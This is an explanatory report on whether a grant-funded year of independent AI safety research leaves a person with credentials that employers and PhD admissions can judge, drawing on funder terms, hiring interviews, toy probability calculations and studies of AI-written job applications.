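# Whether independent AI safety research harms careers by being hard for employers to judge

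## Grant-funded independent research and what it leaves on a CV

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of the people who do it work for an AI company, a university, a government institute or a non-profit. Others do independent research, without an employer or supervisor, and live on a personal grant or savings. They pick a question, work on it for months or sometimes more than a year, and often post the results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These are two linked public websites, without peer review, where people discuss AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend).

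Career advisers use the term career capital for the skills, connections, credentials and reputation that improve a person's later job options. A person can gain some of these without the others. Someone who spends twelve months working alone on a hard problem may become a much better researcher but have no new credential and no manager who can vouch for the improvement. Whether the improvement helps in a job application then depends on whether the work is legible, meaning easy for an outsider to check and value without knowing the person or the subfield. A doctorate from a well-known university is legible to nearly everyone, while a long technical post on an idea that only a handful of specialists follow is legible only to them, however good it is.

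The question is whether a grant-funded year leaves a person with less to show later employers than a job or a PhD would, specifically because outsiders cannot judge it. An independent year can also turn out badly for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to judge, and the size of the problem depends a good deal on which reasons one counts.

### What a grant bought

For years the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of the main places to ask for such money. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation that came out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited resources. According to Lowe Lundin's *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in total. Organisations received some of that, but a large share of the grants went to single people. These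 five come from the period between January 2022 and April 2023:

| Recipient | Purpose | Length | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett Baker | Alignment research | 12 months | $96,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | Research on the inner workings of decision transformers, a type of neural network that chooses actions | 6 months | $50,000 |
| Tamsin Leake | Independent research on formal, mathematical approaches to alignment | 6 months | $30,000 |
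| Chu Chen | Upskilling in technical alignment research | 1 year | $96,000 |
| Simon Möller | Working through a study curriculum and a project, to move into technical AI safety | 6 months | $65,000 |

The grants varied widely in size. Near the top of the range, the fund approved $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, whom it had supported several times before. Near the bottom, it gave $1,000 for the recipient to spend three months studying technical AI safety and finding out whether the work suited her.

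A fund manager set the amount by estimating what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live, then comparing the request with roughly 70% of that figure. If the two were close, the applicant got what they had asked for. Otherwise the manager considered an adjustment, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The discount was a compromise because the fund thought that some of its grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies and did not want to lose them over pay, but it also did not want to attract people who liked the idea of a salary without a boss. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, said he worried about applicants who expected little supervision and thought they could get by without much legible progress.

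A stipend at 70% of an industry salary is also worth less than it sounds. The fund said it did not provide health insurance, office space, operations support, or the financial security of a full-time job. It still expected people to work full-time, about as intensely as they would at an organisation, though with more freedom over how. Habryka estimated that self-employed people need some 20 to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If a manager applied the 70% rule and added nothing for those costs, the grantee was living on the equivalent of between half and three-fifths of an industry salary. People accept similar financial sacrifices to do a PhD, but they get a degree at the end of it.

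What an LTFF grantee had at the end depended partly on the kind of grant. A research grant pays for new results. An upskilling grant pays someone to learn the skills of a field, and the recipient can fulfil it completely without producing any new research. Baker and Chen each received $96,000 for a year, one to do research and the other to learn how, and a recruiter who saw only the fund's name, the amount and the dates could not tell the two grants apart. Many grants combined the two purposes. One recipient got $60,000 for a year of independent research and upskilling, to move from academic philosophy into alignment. Another got $43,600 for seven months of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and learning machine-learning engineering. It would be unfair to judge an upskilling year by its publications, but an employer may do so if the grantee's title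 on the CV is "independent researcher".

Over those sixteen months, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. According to one manager, most people who made such requests didn't want their association with effective altruism and its concerns to become widely known. There are sensible reasons for that, and they can still tell an employer about the grant privately. But they give up the only outside confirmation that came with the money, which is that a funder looked at their proposal and publicly backed it.

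The value of a grant also depends on what the grantee would otherwise have done. When Thomas Larsen evaluated Bloom's application for the LTFF, he encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations too, since he thought people generally got more done there than on their own. Those jobs were very competitive, however, and Larsen considered the grant a good use of money if Bloom didn't get one. For someone who couldn't get such a job, the alternative to an independent year might have been a software job or more months of applications, and a grant that looks poor beside a research post can look quite good beside those. Any comparison of independent researchers with people in jobs must also account for a selection effect, meaning that the two groups differed from the start, because some of the independents are independent only because nobody had hired them yet.

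### Open Philanthropy's transition money

The other large source was Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Its career development and transition funding is for people who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks. It pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of career exploration. It also pays for some independent research, but that was never its main purpose.

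Before the funder changed its name, a staff member who worked on the programme described its terms in an online discussion. Grants were one-off by default, and most ran for less than a year, with PhD programmes as the main exception. When the programme funded independent research, staff sometimes told the recipient explicitly that a renewal was unlikely. The staff member thought most grantees understood this, since few reapplied and the programme's name includes the word "transition".

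The staff member also guessed that most of the people the programme funded found paid positions in under a year. This would be reassuring if true, but the staff member gave no figures and had good reason to think well of the programme. The guess also covered everyone the programme funded, so a high success rate among, say, software engineers who take three months to earn security certificates could hide a low one among physicists who spend ten months on theories of their own.

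A funder that offers a grant for under a year, with no renewal, clearly means it to support the recipient until they find a job, and assumes that someone will be hiring. The recipient therefore has only months to convince an employer, which is little time to produce research, let alone for other people to read and judge it.

### Who pays individuals in late 2026

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* states that the programme aims to support activities "relevant to building career capital", so the funder at least has the right aim. Its examples of suitable applicants mostly involve short periods of preparation for a job: a recent physics PhD who spends six months studying machine learning and trying some interpretability projects, a software engineer who takes three months to prepare for a career in information security, and a management consultant who takes three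 months to explore options and apply for jobs. The longest period outside a degree is a one-year sabbatical for a professor, who has a position to return to. People in any country can apply, and the funder aims to review applications within six weeks. In May 2026 it announced that for the next several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, an organisation best known for its AI safety courses, but would still make the final decisions itself. The programme was still open in November 2026, when Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* listed it alongside a call for founders of new AI safety organisations and another for "capacity-building", meaning work that helps the field grow. Individuals can also apply for capacity-building funding, but Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* states that direct research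 is not its main purpose. None of the three is a very good fit for someone who wants a second year alone on the same research problem.

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* run from $20,000 to $200,000, and by November 2026 the organisation had awarded 84 of them, worth $5.3 million in total, or about $63,000 each. It also offers Rapid Grants of up to $20,000. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 of these, worth $4.3 million in total, or a little over $3,000 each on average. The larger grants come with much more contact than the other programmes advertise. Recipients work full-time, send a short weekly update on what they produced and how their thinking changed, talk regularly with someone at BlueDot about whether to continue, and write a final report. If they find a full-time job, they return the unspent money. BlueDot states that the money is not a salary and that recipients are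 not employees, but the arrangement gives them someone outside the project who has followed it from week to week and could describe it to others, which a year of working alone normally doesn't. It is unclear whether employers give that person's word much weight.

The LTFF has closed and no longer takes new applications. Its managers announced the decision on 11 August 2026, which the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* also gives as the launch date of the fund's successor. They wanted to do other things, and many more funders had entered the field since 2017. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), by the fund's outgoing lead, explains that grants to individuals were also part of the difficulty. They were among the grants that created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, and such grants took up a disproportionate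 amount of time. The managers divided the remaining money into about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects and about $0.9 million to start the successor. Most of the $2.8 million was to go out through Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants. Lightcone Commons accepts applications from individuals, took in the LTFF's pending applications where applicants agreed, and had decided its first round by November 2026.

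They can apply instead to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which typically grants $10,000 to $150,000 and accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time. The new fund has a different emphasis, though. Lundin, who runs it, argues that the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants but too few organisations to employ the people they train. If he is right about the shortage, a transition grant is of limited use to independent researchers, because there are few organisations for them to join.

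### Three ways a year can go wrong

Warnings about independent research, from grantmakers among others, often conflate three harms that have different causes. It helps to ask of each harm whether it would remain if a later employer had unlimited time to read everything the person had done and could understand it as a specialist would.

The LTFF's grant to Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a mathematical theory of learning agents as an approach to alignment, shows how hard good research can be to judge. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged relatively little with her work, found it technically dense, and had not met anyone else who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He relied on positive references and on the understanding Kosoy showed in online discussions, and recommended $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research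 non-profit, paid the other half, so she was not wholly independent.) Habryka had followed alignment research for years and knew whom to ask. A hiring manager at a technology company would have had much less to go on. If that manager turned down a good researcher because the work was hard to judge, that would be the harm this report asks about, and clearer writing or a trusted referee could in principle repair it.

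If the year produced little, an employer who had read all the work would still be unimpressed, and perhaps more so for having read it. Research often fails, and for honest reasons, but people also drift when nobody is expecting work from them. Supervision or a deadline might have helped, but better presentation would not. From the outside, a year that produced little can look identical to one that produced work that is hard to judge. Someone who warns that "independent research looks bad to employers" may mean either problem, and the two call for quite different advice.

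Independent researchers also risk their grants running out. At the end of 2022, with less money available in the field, the LTFF raised its standard for funding, and it estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met even the higher standard. One applicant from that spring emailed twice over four months before getting an answer. A researcher could lose their income in those months even if their work was as good as ever and everyone relevant knew it. They would also lose time and bargaining power, because someone with six weeks of savings takes the job that is on offer. The remedy is a longer grant or a larger reserve, not more legible work. The lost funding can still hurt how their CV looks, because an employer who sees a one-year grant followed by a gap can't tell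 whether the funder was disappointed, had run short of money, or had never meant to pay for a second year.

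## Why employers may discount an independent year

Employers reading a CV have to guess from indirect signs how good the person would be at the job. Some invented numbers help show how an independent year changes that guess.

Suppose 200 people apply for research jobs after a year of independent research, and the employer believes 30% of them are strong researchers. That makes 60 strong applicants and 140 others. Suppose also that a strong researcher has a 60% chance of producing a result within the year that the employer can check, such as a paper with working code, while anyone else has a 10% chance. Then 36 of the strong applicants and 14 of the others have a result to show, so an applicant with a result has a 72% chance (36/50) of being strong. Of the 150 applicants without a result, 24 are strong, which is 16%. The employer would therefore lower its estimate from 30% to 16% for most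 of the applicants, even with no prejudice against independent research.

Suppose a strong researcher gets a good result in a subfield the employer doesn't know. An employer who understood the work would estimate a 72% chance that the researcher is strong. One who treats work they can't follow as no work at all would estimate 16%, and one who admits to having learned nothing from the year would stay at 30%. Employers who know that they miss some good work fall between 16% and 30%. For instance, if they expect to miss half of all good results, they group 18 strong applicants and 7 others with the 150 who had nothing to show. Of those 175 people, 42 are strong, or 24%. The harm from illegibility is therefore a loss of 42 to 56 percentage points, which occurs only because the employer couldn't judge the work.

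The 24 strong applicants who got no result are also at 16%, but a better-informed reader wouldn't help them because they have no work to show. A grant running out doesn't affect the calculation unless the employer takes the end of funding as a judgment on the work.

If employers could judge all of a strong researcher's work, their estimate would rise from 30% to an average of about 50% after the year (a 60% chance of 72% and a 40% chance of 16%). If they could judge none of it, and knew that, the estimate would stay at 30%. Illegibility alone would lower the estimate only if employers mistook work they couldn't judge for work that wasn't done. But applicants also compete with people who spent the year differently, so staying at 30% is a loss if the researcher could have had a job that ended with a good reference.

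### What labs and non-profits look for

In late 2025 MATS, a mentored fellowship that pays newcomers to do fixed-term research under an established researcher, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. According to MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, the dominant hiring signal was having worked directly with the candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. This gave employers much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers rely on this evidence because supervisors are scarce. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, so organisations look for people who need little supervision and feel they can't risk hiring the wrong ones.

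This is bad news for people who work alone, and better writing would only partly fix it. A clear paper lets an employer judge the result, but it doesn't show how long the author took, how many dead ends they pursued for too long, or how they react when a colleague tells them they are wrong. Only someone who watched them work would know. The interviewees put little weight on generic academic recommendations because, they complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. They wanted an evaluation from a safety researcher whose standards they already knew.

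The same interviewees said that three-month fellowships are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Someone who has sustained a good project alone for a year has demonstrated the independence these employers find hard to test. But employers may never give that applicant a chance to explain the project unless someone they trust followed it. Some organisations suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates. Such a trial would suit an independent researcher with strong skills but no referee.

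Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, similarly said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that applicants need a real output with their name on it, references from people whom employers trust, and enough technical skill for the job. Formal credentials seem to matter less, at least for getting into MATS, since about 20% of its fellows have no bachelor's degree and only about 15% have a PhD. Kidd also said that organisations had money and wanted to hire but struggled to find people who met their standard, and that the best candidates would always find jobs. If so, independent researchers who meet the standard have more trouble showing it than finding vacancies.

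MATS has an obvious interest in its interviewees' praise for mentored fellowships, because it promotes such fellowships to employers and donors. It describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not as a quantitative study. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which Kidd introduced in 2024, drew on an earlier round of 31 interviews and likewise presented a collective view without saying who held which opinion. MATS has not formally checked how accurate that report's predictions were. Still, the claim about references is plausible for any small field where people know each other. It matters in practice in 2026 because, by one estimate made in April, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year, and most of them will presumably have a mentor to name as a reference.

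Researchers with an unusual agenda of their own, who often work independently, also face low demand. Employers mostly want what MATS calls "iterators", who develop existing lines of research through experiments, rather than "connectors", who create new ones. Kidd said on the podcast that hardly anyone hires connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often run organisations themselves. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. That may eventually help today's independent researchers, but even employers who want new ideas will still find them the hardest kind of work to judge.

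Engineering skill is easier to show without a referee. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a career advice organisation, reports as a rough test that Google DeepMind's safety team would probably want to interview you if you can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and your interests match theirs. For software engineers, a hiring manager at Anthropic set a similar bar of writing a complex new feature, or fixing a very serious bug, in a major machine-learning library within a few weeks. A few hundred hours is two or three months of full-time work, so a person on a one-year upskilling grant has time to pass either test with months to spare. The guide advises people to upload such work to GitHub, a code-sharing site, or write about it on a blog, so they can prove they did it.

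Parts of this advice date from 2023, and a reproduced paper is probably weaker evidence of skill now that AI agents write so much code. Interviewees told MATS that automation was raising the standard people had to meet, because experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. They also wanted candidates who could find their way around large shared codebases and coordinate with other teams, which is hard to practise alone. Many of the jobs that turn safety research into working products go to engineers AI companies already employ.

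Theoretical work has fewer employers, and their hiring criteria are vaguer. As of 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was open to hiring people without a research background. According to 80,000 Hours, it looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and evidence of having thought hard about alignment. An independent year could provide all of this. A specialist would also read the candidate's work, so someone whose work was good but difficult would have had a much better chance there than at an ordinary software company.

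### What PhD admissions require

Independent researchers who want to go into academia are judged by different people. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme would probably take something like a first-author workshop paper, a third-author paper at a major conference, and references, most likely from academics in machine learning. A person working alone could write the workshop paper, but the third-author paper requires collaborators, and the references require professors who have worked with the applicant. 80,000 Hours warns that people may need to spend a year or two as a research assistant to get all this. A year on a personal grant is a poor substitute unless the grantee spends it working with an academic group.

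The readers may also be less familiar with the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared wariness of AI safety to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, she also said that safety had become very popular in computer science departments and that academia was "not hurting for students". A professor who has plenty of applicants with ordinary papers has little reason to spend an afternoon reading a long post written in another community's vocabulary. But growing interest in the subject should mean that more professors can understand such work than a few years ago.

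### The warnings, and what people replied

The best-known warning about later careers comes from a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), apparently the AI researcher Adam Gleave. Answering questions from the public that December, he wrote that long-term independent research "still seems much worse than working for an org", especially for people who might later want a more traditional career. He added that he would love to be proven wrong.

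His main reason was the structure and mentorship that an organisation can provide. That is a worry about people doing less good work on their own, so it belongs with the harm of an unproductive year. His remark about traditional careers comes closer to illegibility, but he didn't explain it. He might have meant that university committees can't judge the work, that they can judge it but want papers, or that the research would be worse. People who cite him for the view that employers can't judge independent work are adding a claim he didn't make.

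But Gleave had also argued in the same session that a grant for independent work can make some candidates safer to hire. Most employers avoid risk, because dismissing people is bad for morale and probation takes up supervisors' time, so they pass over candidates who might turn out to be either excellent or poor. A grant can give such a candidate a more substantial portfolio, as with the applicant in the invented example who goes from 30% to 72%. The two views are compatible, since a limited period that ends in a portfolio is very different from years of working alone.

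Gleave was also fairly optimistic that a competent reader could judge a portfolio. He had screened candidates in both financial trading and AI research, and found AI easier because "you can actually read the person's work", whereas in finance it was usually confidential. He thought that past work and a conversation would show whether someone could turn a vague intuition into a precise problem and criticise their own ideas harshly. This is good evidence that safety research is not inherently hard to judge. But Gleave is an AI researcher who knew the field, and he said that screening always involved a lot of guesswork.

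Another participant in the session objected that there weren't enough jobs. Entry-level posts in AI safety were so competitive, they said, that rejection was not a strong sign that someone would have done the job badly. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed too. He often saw extremely talented people rejected from AI PhD programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier. He liked grants as a bridge for people who would probably be employable within a few years, but if organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster.

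The objection matters because it affects the estimate an employer should start from. If nearly every strong researcher could get a job, an employer would be right to doubt those who had worked alone, and the starting estimate in the example would be well below 30%. When organisations turn away many strong people, an employer can infer much less from someone's independence. In 2020 Gleave thought that most safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still mentoring people properly. In early 2026 Kidd estimated that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year and FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, twofold. These are two of the faster-growing employers, and supervisors are still scarce, but an employer might reasonably treat a rejection as stronger evidence now than in 2020.

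The participant also said that the founders of the existing safety organisations had no AI safety mentors, and that current independent researchers have more support than the founders had. That is true, but we know about those founders because they succeeded. We don't hear about the people who tried the same thing and gave up, so the founders are weak evidence of how a typical independent year turns out.

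A different LTFF manager has called independent research "a pretty big trap" for certain people, saying it could waste a lot of their talent and lead to some bad experiences. The manager was objecting to the claim that the fund was sceptical of independent researchers, and said in the same comment that many great things would come out of independent research. The warning is about unproductive years and doesn't mention employers, so it would apply equally to someone who never intended to look for a job.

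The critic in that exchange replied that graduate school could also waste talent and make people miserable, and lasts five to ten times as long, so the fund should be proportionally more hesitant to pay for it. The manager answered that the risk doesn't rise in proportion to the length, because many people leave a PhD when it doesn't suit them, but admitted being even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. The critic then suggested reminding grantees that they could stop at any time and return the remaining money, which the manager thought the fund had done a few times. That seems sensible, since stopping after three bad months leaves a much smaller gap in a CV than finishing the year out of duty.

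A researcher at FAR AI made the clearest argument about CVs, soon after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in late 2022 made the field's funding uncertain. The researcher wrote that independent research was very risky for career capital, because a couple of years of it "will not sound great in your CV" if it yielded no papers, code libraries or other good output. The researcher added that someone who did a mediocre PhD without any great insights would at least have the title.

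Both people in this comparison produced little, but the university still gives the PhD student a credential that employers understand. The warning therefore concerns unproductive years rather than good work that outsiders failed to recognise, though it does show why such years may harm an independent researcher more than a student. The comparison is a bit generous to the PhD, which according to 80,000 Hours takes four to six years and often involves long periods alone with very little supervision. A fair comparison would set the mediocre doctorate against a failed independent year followed by three to five years of employment, and it isn't obvious that the doctorate is the better choice. It would also have to include the students who leave without the degree.

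The warning about Open Philanthropy's money concerned a different risk, that the grant would run out. In the online discussion where a staff member described the funder's transition grants, a critic of the funder advised people not to quit a job for the promise of one year's support. The critic argued that changing careers usually takes longer than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on fitting the funder's political priorities or its concern for its reputation. The critic suggested trying to negotiate two or three years, or finding another funder as a backstop. The critic also told people not to sacrifice much career capital in the hope of later funding, but the reason was the weak bargaining position of people short of money, who in this field often end up at a large AI company. Open Philanthropy itself doesn't appear to have warned publicly that employers can't judge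 independent work.

None of these people cited data on hiring decisions. They spoke from experience, in some cases a lot of it, but grantmakers mostly see who applies for another grant and hear much less about who gets an interview. A direct test would be to send employers pairs of applications that differ only in whether the candidate spent the past year on a grant or in a job. Even that would miss much of what matters in AI safety, where many hires depend on a recommendation from someone the employer knows.

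### Making your own certificate

One PhD student, who had been doing independent safety research on the side for about a year, tried to explain why such research can look like a bad idea in principle. Doing it well requires setting an agenda, organising yourself and correcting your own mistakes. Existing institutions will often want to hire someone who can do all that, and someone who can't probably won't produce very good research. An employer could use the same reasoning to assume that a good researcher would have had a job, and so dismiss an applicant without reading their work.

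The student thought the paradox was only apparent, and listed several kinds of people it doesn't fit. Some have an agenda that no existing group is pursuing. Others are between jobs or degrees, don't want full-time employment, or are good enough for a post but can't get one because there are too few. An employer can't tell which of these applies from the words "independent researcher", so the applicant should explain it, for example by saying "No group was working on this question, and here is what I found."

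The student also said that most career paths end with some kind of certificate, whereas in independent research "you basically have to make the certificate yourself". Without firm direction, a researcher would typically meet unexpected obstacles, cut the project's scope repeatedly, and write up an unfinished fragment as the grant ended. To avoid this, the student recommended writing a plan of two or three pages and showing it to someone more senior before starting, looking for collaborators, and committing from the first day to publish an answer to the research question, even if the answer was that nothing had worked. A researcher who wants a job afterwards could aim to show that they understand the frontier of their area and can contribute to it.

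Most of this advice would make the year more productive, and some would also make it easier for employers to judge. A senior person who commented on the plan in month one and read the results in month ten is not a supervisor, but can say more about the researcher than anyone else could. Publishing a negative result is also more useful to employers than publishing nothing, because they can at least distinguish someone who tried a reasonable idea and honestly reported that it failed from someone who did nothing.

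## Whether public writing can stand in for credentials

Defenders of independent research argue that researchers who lack credentials can instead publish their work where specialists will see it. They can post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where established researchers read and criticise posts in the comments. A funder or employer can later read both the work and the criticism, without needing a university or former boss to vouch for the researcher.

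### The case for publishing

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes this route most fully. Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018, got his first grant about a year later and never went to graduate school. When he wrote the post, he was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He published most of his research on the two forums. A grant application took him about a day because he had already done most of the work of persuading funders by publishing online.

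Wentworth argued that alignment had no shared framework, so researchers couldn't assume readers would see why a problem mattered or why a method might work on it. He considered explaining this a central part of the job, and also how researchers got paid. He thought public writing was probably the main way for newcomers to get a grant. He advised them to say which problems they considered most important and how they hoped to solve them, with plenty of examples, and guessed that a large majority of people who could do this clearly got funded. When a commenter proposed an eight-week trial, he suggested twelve to sixteen weeks and said that writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results.

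This is good advice for getting a grant, but getting a job may be harder. Wentworth speculated that he and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications, would rank applicants quite differently but mostly agree on who deserved funding. Money was abundant then, so a funder could back a project based on a view it thought was probably wrong, as long as the view was plausible. An employer with one vacancy has to rank the applicants, which is where Wentworth expected disagreement.

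In a September 2025 guide for newcomers, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors MATS fellows, called public research output their best credential for getting a job, a PhD place or a mentor, because it proves that they can carry out a project and find something interesting. He thought that if the work was good enough, nobody would care whether it came from a prestigious university or a "random independent researcher". He said blog posts are fine to start with, but a paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, is "much more legible than a blog post" and takes little extra effort once a good post exists. Workshops at the major machine-learning conferences add peer review with a fairly low bar. The conferences themselves have a much higher bar, though Nanda thought their acceptance decisions were noisy.

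Nanda thinks his own subfield is unusually easy to learn alone, since experiments take few resources and a first project can take less than a week. Theorists can't produce checkable results so quickly. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* argues that the most important technical problems tend to be illegible, which makes it harder for people working on them to get funding, research positions and mentors. If that is right, newcomers who choose projects that will make a neat paper may be working on less important problems.

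### Who reads the posts

Posting something doesn't mean anyone qualified will read it. Wentworth warned that many experienced researchers ignored most posts they didn't find promising, partly because explaining what was wrong took a lot of work and there were too many posts. He recommended messaging people to ask for feedback, which made them much more likely to give it.

A 50-year-old independent researcher commented that newcomers could see the forums as a place that welcomes every new idea, or as a place where alignment researchers spend time with others who like the same problems and style of work. The commenter thought the two views were about equally valid, and told newcomers not to tie their self-worth to the forum, because good new ideas might attract little interest there. So employers shouldn't conclude much from a post's lack of comments, though some employers surely will.

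The Alignment Forum is more selective. According to Transformer, people must gain "significant trust" from existing members before they can join. They can do this by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, but working on alignment professionally isn't enough. An employer who knows this could reasonably treat membership as a modest credential, but most employers outside AI safety will never have heard of the forum.

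Public writing did help another commenter, who took up alignment as a hobby in 2019. The commenter's first ideas were bad, but the next ones were better. After about a year of blogging about them, the commenter applied to the LTFF, which rejected the application but explained what was missing. Someone passed the application on, and another funder offered a grant a few months later. The commenter had kept an ordinary industry job until then, so the CV would have had no gap if the blogging had failed. For people whose jobs leave them enough energy, this seems a much safer way to find out whether anyone values their ideas than taking a year off.

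Some people think they shouldn't publish their best ideas at all. A software engineer who hoped to move into alignment worried that many alignment ideas could also speed up AI capabilities, so making work easy to judge would sometimes conflict with keeping it secure. The engineer thought that public notes on technical reading would mostly show conscientiousness, and that a separate demonstration project would take time away from research. The concern about publishing is reasonable, but it doesn't help an employer judge an applicant, because someone with no good ideas could say the same thing. Showing the work privately to a trusted senior researcher would help more. The engineer was about to get a similar opportunity in the online part of a MATS stream that Wentworth ran.

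### Readers outside the community

A forum post has less value in a university department. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". He has also written on LessWrong that some claims on the site lead established researchers to think its users know little and are very sure of themselves. A professor who thinks this may hold the site against an applicant before reading the post.

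Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so often reinvent existing methods. Nanda also lists repeating existing work as a common mistake. A reviewer who knows the older literature might catch the repetition when forum readers don't, which is a good reason to submit to a workshop even if no employer cares about workshops.

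In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual venues. They were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy. The first reason may make sense at an established organisation, but independent newcomers usually don't have those contacts yet. Lack of time is a better reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is half of a six-month grant.

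An arXiv paper avoids the wait, but since 21 January 2026 first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a recognised university or research institution was enough. Most independent researchers had no such address, so the change mainly removes an advantage that other people had. Independent researchers still have to find an endorser, and arXiv recommends asking someone they know personally, such as a thesis adviser. The endorser doesn't have to check that the paper is correct, so an endorsement is weak evidence of quality.

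An arXiv restriction on review articles and position papers in computer science could matter more. 404 Media reported that these papers must now pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimated that the rule on reviews would keep out nearly half of the papers in arXiv's Computers & Society category but only 3% of those in Computer Vision. A conceptual alignment post that argues for a new way of seeing a problem could easily count as a position paper. If so, the researchers whose work is hardest to judge are also the least able to publish their posts as preprints.

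### When AI can write the post

Writing used to be evidence of ability partly because it took effort. Someone who had published six clear technical posts had probably thought about the subject for months, but an applicant can now use AI to produce six clear-looking posts in an afternoon.

In March 2026 LessWrong told authors to put any text that an AI had written or substantially edited into a labelled block. The rule doesn't apply to light editing, code, or facts that an AI helped to find. Software automatically rejects posts with too much AI text outside the blocks, even from established users. First-time writers can't include any AI-written text, and LessWrong's guidance compares a first post to a job application. The moderators reason that readers treat a post as testimony. A reader who asks why the author is so confident of a claim isn't helped by learning that the author didn't write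 the sentence and isn't that confident.

The EA Forum (2026), a similar site for people in effective altruism, has stopped relying on authors to disclose their use of AI. Some had posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. Since July, it has labelled posts automatically using a detector's score. One moderator reported seeing a lot of posts that looked worth reading but contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth.

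An AI-text detector doesn't show whether the author understands the subject, since an expert can use AI heavily and still stand behind every claim, and a beginner may write every word and have nothing to say. Nanda objected to LessWrong's rule because, as he read it, he would have had to label several popular posts he had written with substantial AI help, including the guide for newcomers. The moderators replied that those posts were fine, and their detector scored them at zero.

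In the earlier example of 200 applicants, a result raised the employer's estimate of the chance that an applicant was strong from 30% to 72%. Suppose AI lets the weaker applicants produce a convincing result with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. Then 56 weaker applicants have a result, as do the same 36 strong ones, so a result raises the estimate only to 39% (36/92). Without a result, the estimate falls to 22% (24/108). After a year, the estimate for a strong researcher would average about 32%, down from about 50% in the earlier example and barely above the starting 30%.

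This assumes that AI helps only the weaker applicants. If AI also raises a strong researcher's chance of a result from 60% to 90%, the estimated chance that an applicant is strong is 49% (54/110) with a result and falls to 7% (6/90) without one. Publishing something then becomes close to an entry requirement.

The 0.4 figure is invented, but several studies suggest that the direction is right. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short tasks. Before AI writing tools spread, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulated market where written applications carried no information,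 employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses 5.8 million bids from the same site to study the launch of its AI tool for writing cover letters. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and by 36% for letters written without the tool. Employers may well give less weight to an independent researcher's posts too, even if the researcher writes every one without AI.

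Experiments in hiring and start-up investing found a milder effect. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) estimated that giving applicants access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4 to 9% less accurate. Accuracy improved for applicants from countries where English isn't the main language, presumably because poor English had been hiding their ability. That matters for independent researchers, since many funders accept applications from any country.

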